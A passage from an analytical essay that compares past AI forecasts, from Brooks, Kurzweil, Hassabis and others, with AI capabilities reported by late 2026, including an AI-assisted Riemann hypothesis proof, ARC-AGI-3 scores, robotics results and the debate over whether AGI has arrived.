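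Brooks's predictions about software are harder to judge. He predicted that no lab would demonstrate a conversational agent that kept track of long-term context and didn't easily fall into recognisable patterns before 2023, and he gave 2025 as the date for deployed systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It lost track of long conversations and had very recognisable habits, so he can argue that it didn't qualify, but the date was at best a close call. He also predicted press stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, but whatever the press wrote, deep learning was later used to build ChatGPT.

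### Things that AI was not supposed to do soon

Some confident pessimistic forecasts have been as wrong as Simon's optimistic ones. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. Less than 19 years later, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Marcus dismissed rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy" and was proved wrong little more than a year later. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad gold that it won in 2025.

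The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did better. In a 1965 report for RAND, he argued that the AI methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser found the critique largely correct and impressive in hindsight. But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could never do something when he meant a computer programmed with those methods, and that broader claim did not hold up. Current arguments that language models will never reach AGI may likewise be right about language models, but we could infer little from them about when some other design will get there.

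Scepticism that turns out to be wrong usually leaves less of a record, because people rarely attach a date to it. The journalist Dylan Matthews once thought that people who staked their careers on AI were making a bad bet. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says the bet succeeded more than he could have imagined. He had given no year or probability, so nobody could have entered his doubts in a dataset.

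Armstrong and Sotala came close to making a mistake of this kind. In 2012 they used the Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved 14 years later, as their example of a problem that needs insight, so nobody can predict when it will be solved. They added that its age suggested it probably wouldn't be solved soon.

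## What AI could do by late 2026, compared with what was predicted

In 2026 AI proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics, but by the middle of that year nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered house. How close an open prediction seems to coming true depends largely on which of these abilities its definition covers.

### Mathematics and computer science

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly prime numbers are spread. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day. They could do so quickly because Alpöge had released it in Lean, a programming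 language that lets a computer check every logical step. The proof was about 17 million lines long. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his own expertise, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the result.

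Few people had expected this Millennium Prize problem to be solved so soon. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of this one might come in 2050. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports both forecasts, which were made after most of that year's warning signs had appeared.

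A month earlier, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies relied. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. There are $2^n$ possible settings, and the hypothesis was that any method needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed $c$ above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. An internal Claude model found the core of the method without human input. OpenAI also announced a refutation.

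Two invented running times, $2^{n/10}$ and $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, show why the exponent matters. With 100 variables, both come to $2^{10}$, or about a thousand steps. With 10,000 variables, the first is $2^{1000}$ and the second is $2^{100}$, and neither is feasible in practice. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field. But in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, he says that AI now looks set to do most of the solving while people verify and explain "until next year, when AI progresses further".

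FrontierMath's Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, tests whether AI can find definite answers to research-level problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 97.6%, so the test can now measure little further progress.

### Working out an unfamiliar game

In ARC-AGI-3, an AI plays simple turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules, and even the goal, by trying things. Mathematics problems mostly don't test this ability. People can solve all of the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that leading models scored below 1% when the test came out in late March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% in November.

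Those scores are from the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With an adapted setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard setup. But the people who played them could remember their earlier reasoning, so in that respect the adapted setup is the fairer comparison. Since the perfect score shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can work out the rules, its 30-point drop on the standard setup suggests that it is still poor at deciding what it will need to know later.

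ARC Prize, which runs the test, had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. It recruited about 500 members of the public, without selecting for puzzle-solving ability, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline excludes people who didn't finish the level, so if anything the comparison understates the AI's advantage.

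AI companies have known the format since March, though, and may have trained their models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's jump with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. On Witness, Opus 5 improved far less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Nobody has shown the same of GPT-6.2 Astra, but a score of 100% in November is still weaker evidence of general learning ability than the same score in March would have been.

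### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, a skill that matters directly for forecasts of automated AI research. They set eight open-ended research tasks, used a fixed coding agent to run the experiments, and recruited 24 human experts for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each task.

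There are reasons to be cautious about the result. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that the test may have more to do with designing experiments than with research taste. He also reports a critic's view that the test has serious problems, and he suspects that some of GPT-6.2 Astra's even higher score comes from leaked material. The test also supplies the research question, whereas a researcher running a laboratory has to decide which questions are worth a year of work.

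### Ordinary homes

Brooks predicted in 2018 that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to navigate almost any American home before 2026. In mid-2026, he found that nobody had yet done so. He complains that the "homes" in humanoid robot videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people in them. He knows about real homes from co-founding a company that has sold tens of millions of cleaning robots.

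His review predates GPT-6 Astra, which is surprisingly good with robot arms. It painted the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, sliced cucumbers and briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of models built specifically for robots. But Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that the model has to stop for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which is too slow for most tasks, and is far too large to run on board a robot. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on another robotics benchmark, Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%.

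People are still well ahead of AI at physical work, but Brooks's summer assessment will probably be out of date soon. Within a few months, a general-purpose model has become much better at controlling a robot arm at a table, which requires seeing, planning and gripping, though not climbing stairs or avoiding a toddler.

### Learning on the job

In April, Hassabis named continuous learning as one of the gaps. AI models don't automatically update their underlying knowledge when they encounter new information, as Tom's Guide explains.

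In the ARC games, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, the required moves and their order. But *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* ("GPT-6 is much more capable, but the industry still has no consensus on AGI"; 虎嗅网, 2026) points out that the model discarded the notation afterwards and couldn't build on it in later tasks. AI companies partly make up for this by releasing better models every few months, but that doesn't let a particular model get better at one employer's job the way a new recruit does.

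Some of the gap may come from the software around the models. The adapted ARC setup changed only what GPT-6 Astra could retain between moves, and the model's best score rose by 37 points. Better memory software might help as much with a month of office work, though nobody has yet shown this. If it does, this weakness could disappear without any new theory of learning.

### Long tasks

虎嗅网 also reports that GPT-6 Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but on tasks of only 70 minutes with an 80% rate. In May, METR had already reported 3.1 hours at 80% for Anthropic's Mythos, so either Astra was less reliable than an older rival or the two figures come from different tests.

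The two Astra figures say something about how it fails. Twelve hours is roughly ten tasks of 70 minutes. If each had an independent 80% chance of success and the model never repaired a mistake, the chance of getting through all ten would be

$$0.8^{10}\approx 11\%.$$

The reported figure is 50%. The model must therefore be either catching many of its errors or failing mostly at certain kinds of work while handling other kinds reliably at almost any length. Either would be good news for its developers, but an employer still can't give it a day and a half of work and assume the result will be correct.

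Accounts of real use suggest that judgement is often the problem. An AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. This is only one shop, and people lose money on new shops too, but they don't usually need to be reminded to pay the rent. When Every, a company of about 30 people, tried GPT-6.2 Astra on its own work, it found that the model stopped too soon on complete software projects and wrote worse than before. People with hard mathematical problems told Mowshowitz they loved the model, but he complained that it could solve extremely hard problems and still struggle to work out what the user wanted.

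AI also scores much lower on practical tests than on mathematics tests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

### Use at work

In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, no more than before. 虎嗅网 cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. It also cites an estimate that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected.

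These figures measure adoption, which hardly any of the open predictions are about. Low use is weak evidence of limited capability. A system that could do whole jobs cheaply would presumably raise profits at more companies, but adoption can lag far behind a technology, as it did with electric motors.

### The open predictions

| Forecaster | Event as defined | Date | How much of the definition was met by December 2026 |
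|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | an AI passes the Turing test under the rules of his bet | end of 2029 | untested; AI has passed shorter versions |
| Kurzweil | AGI that is an expert in every field at once | 2029 | met in parts of mathematics and computer science, not in every field |
| Son | AI one to ten times smarter than humans | 2030 | arguable at the lower end; no agreed measure |
| Son | superintelligence, 10,000 times smarter than a human brain | 2035 | not met on any reasonable reading |
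| Musk | AI smarter than all humans together | 2030 or 2031 | not met overall; some results that no human had published |
| Hassabis | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | much of it met; continuous learning, memory and consistency still lacking |
| Respondents to Grace's 2023 survey | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | met for some computer tasks, far from met for physical ones |
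| LEAP's experts | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | median 2050, if it happens by 2100 | perhaps met in a few occupations, not in every one |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would prefer it to the world's best human team working without AI | probably 2027 | partly met; AI designs some experiments better, but people still direct the research |

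Two of these dates have been superseded. Son now expects superintelligence by 2028, and Grace's later survey moved HLMI to 2042.

Son's forecast for 2030, an AI one to ten times as smart as a human, could be the easiest in the table or one of the hardest. The lower end means human level, or AGI, so anyone who thinks AGI exists should say he has already been proved right. The upper end is as hard to measure as his 10,000 times.

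Musk's forecast compares AI with what humanity can do together. The Riemann hypothesis is a less clear case of AI beating everyone than it looks, because hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and had shown it to colleagues months before. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. If it holds up, AI finished a proof first, but humanity was about to get there anyway. Even if it fails, an AI that beats all humans at proving theorems would still have to beat them at everything else before Musk's description applied.

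HLMI depends on progress in robotics and LEAP's AGI does not, although the two definitions sound similar. HLMI can't be reached until robots can do physical tasks such as washing an elderly person or unloading a van. LEAP's AGI depends on whichever office occupation proves hardest to automate.

An AI counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher if a company would prefer it to human researchers who have no AI help. TasteVal suggests that AI can already choose experiments better than good human researchers, and Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting them. The definition may also be easier to meet than it sounds, because a company might prefer the AI for being fast and running in thousands of copies, even if its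 ideas were less original. Outsiders would then have to rely on the company's own account of which it preferred.

In 2029, an AI could meet Kurzweil's definition but not Hassabis's. This would happen if it had expert knowledge of every field but never learned anything new on the job, which is fairly likely on present trends.

### Does AGI already exist?

Several prominent people say that current AI already counts as AGI. The most careful version of the argument appeared in a *Nature* Comment in early 2026, quoted in treeofwoe's *Well, That Happened Fast*. It rests on the assumption that people have general intelligence and on a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Its conclusion is that, by such standards, the long-standing problem of creating AGI "has been solved". The argument is strong against anyone who rejects AGI by pointing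 to a single thing that AI can't do, because a surgeon who can't read Finnish or prove a theorem still has general intelligence.

The claims made in September were looser. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said it had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. According to 虎嗅网, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a guiding idea. Tom's Hardware reports that Huang dated AGI to March 2026. That month, leading models scored below 1% on games that members of the public could solve.

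The best reply to the *Nature* argument is that people can learn the skills they lack. A surgeon who can't read Finnish could learn to, and would still remember it the following year. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, lacking a skill matters much less than being unable to learn it. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a major milestone but would not call it AGI, because the games in its test have fixed rules and clear goals, and the real world usually doesn't.

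Marcus raised a different objection in August, when OpenAI was still testing Astra internally. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he accused enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, or inferring the quality of the whole from one part. He argued that mathematics is a special case because a computer can verify the answers and generate unlimited correct examples for training, whereas nobody can verify a military strategy that way. His suggestion that Astra might be good only at certain kinds of mathematics now looks wrong. His main argument has held up better. The results in ordinary office work are much less impressive than those in mathematics, as he would expect. Astra's skill with robot arms is the hardest evidence for him to explain, because the model was not built mainly for robotics.

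The case for AGI also relies partly on combining the achievements of different systems. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, but the proof came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which only formalised and checked it. As AGI Society points out, the achievements of several systems aren't evidence that any one of them can do it all.

虎嗅网 argues more simply that if AI had really reached AGI, people would have stopped arguing about it. This is unconvincing, because people who define AGI differently could agree on what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

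An AI that outperforms a typical adult on most short computer tasks almost certainly exists, and anyone who defines AGI that way can reasonably say it has arrived. All the AGI forecasts in the table set a higher bar. In 2024, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and agreed that an AI completing eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus wrote in August that he would be surprised if Astra managed five.
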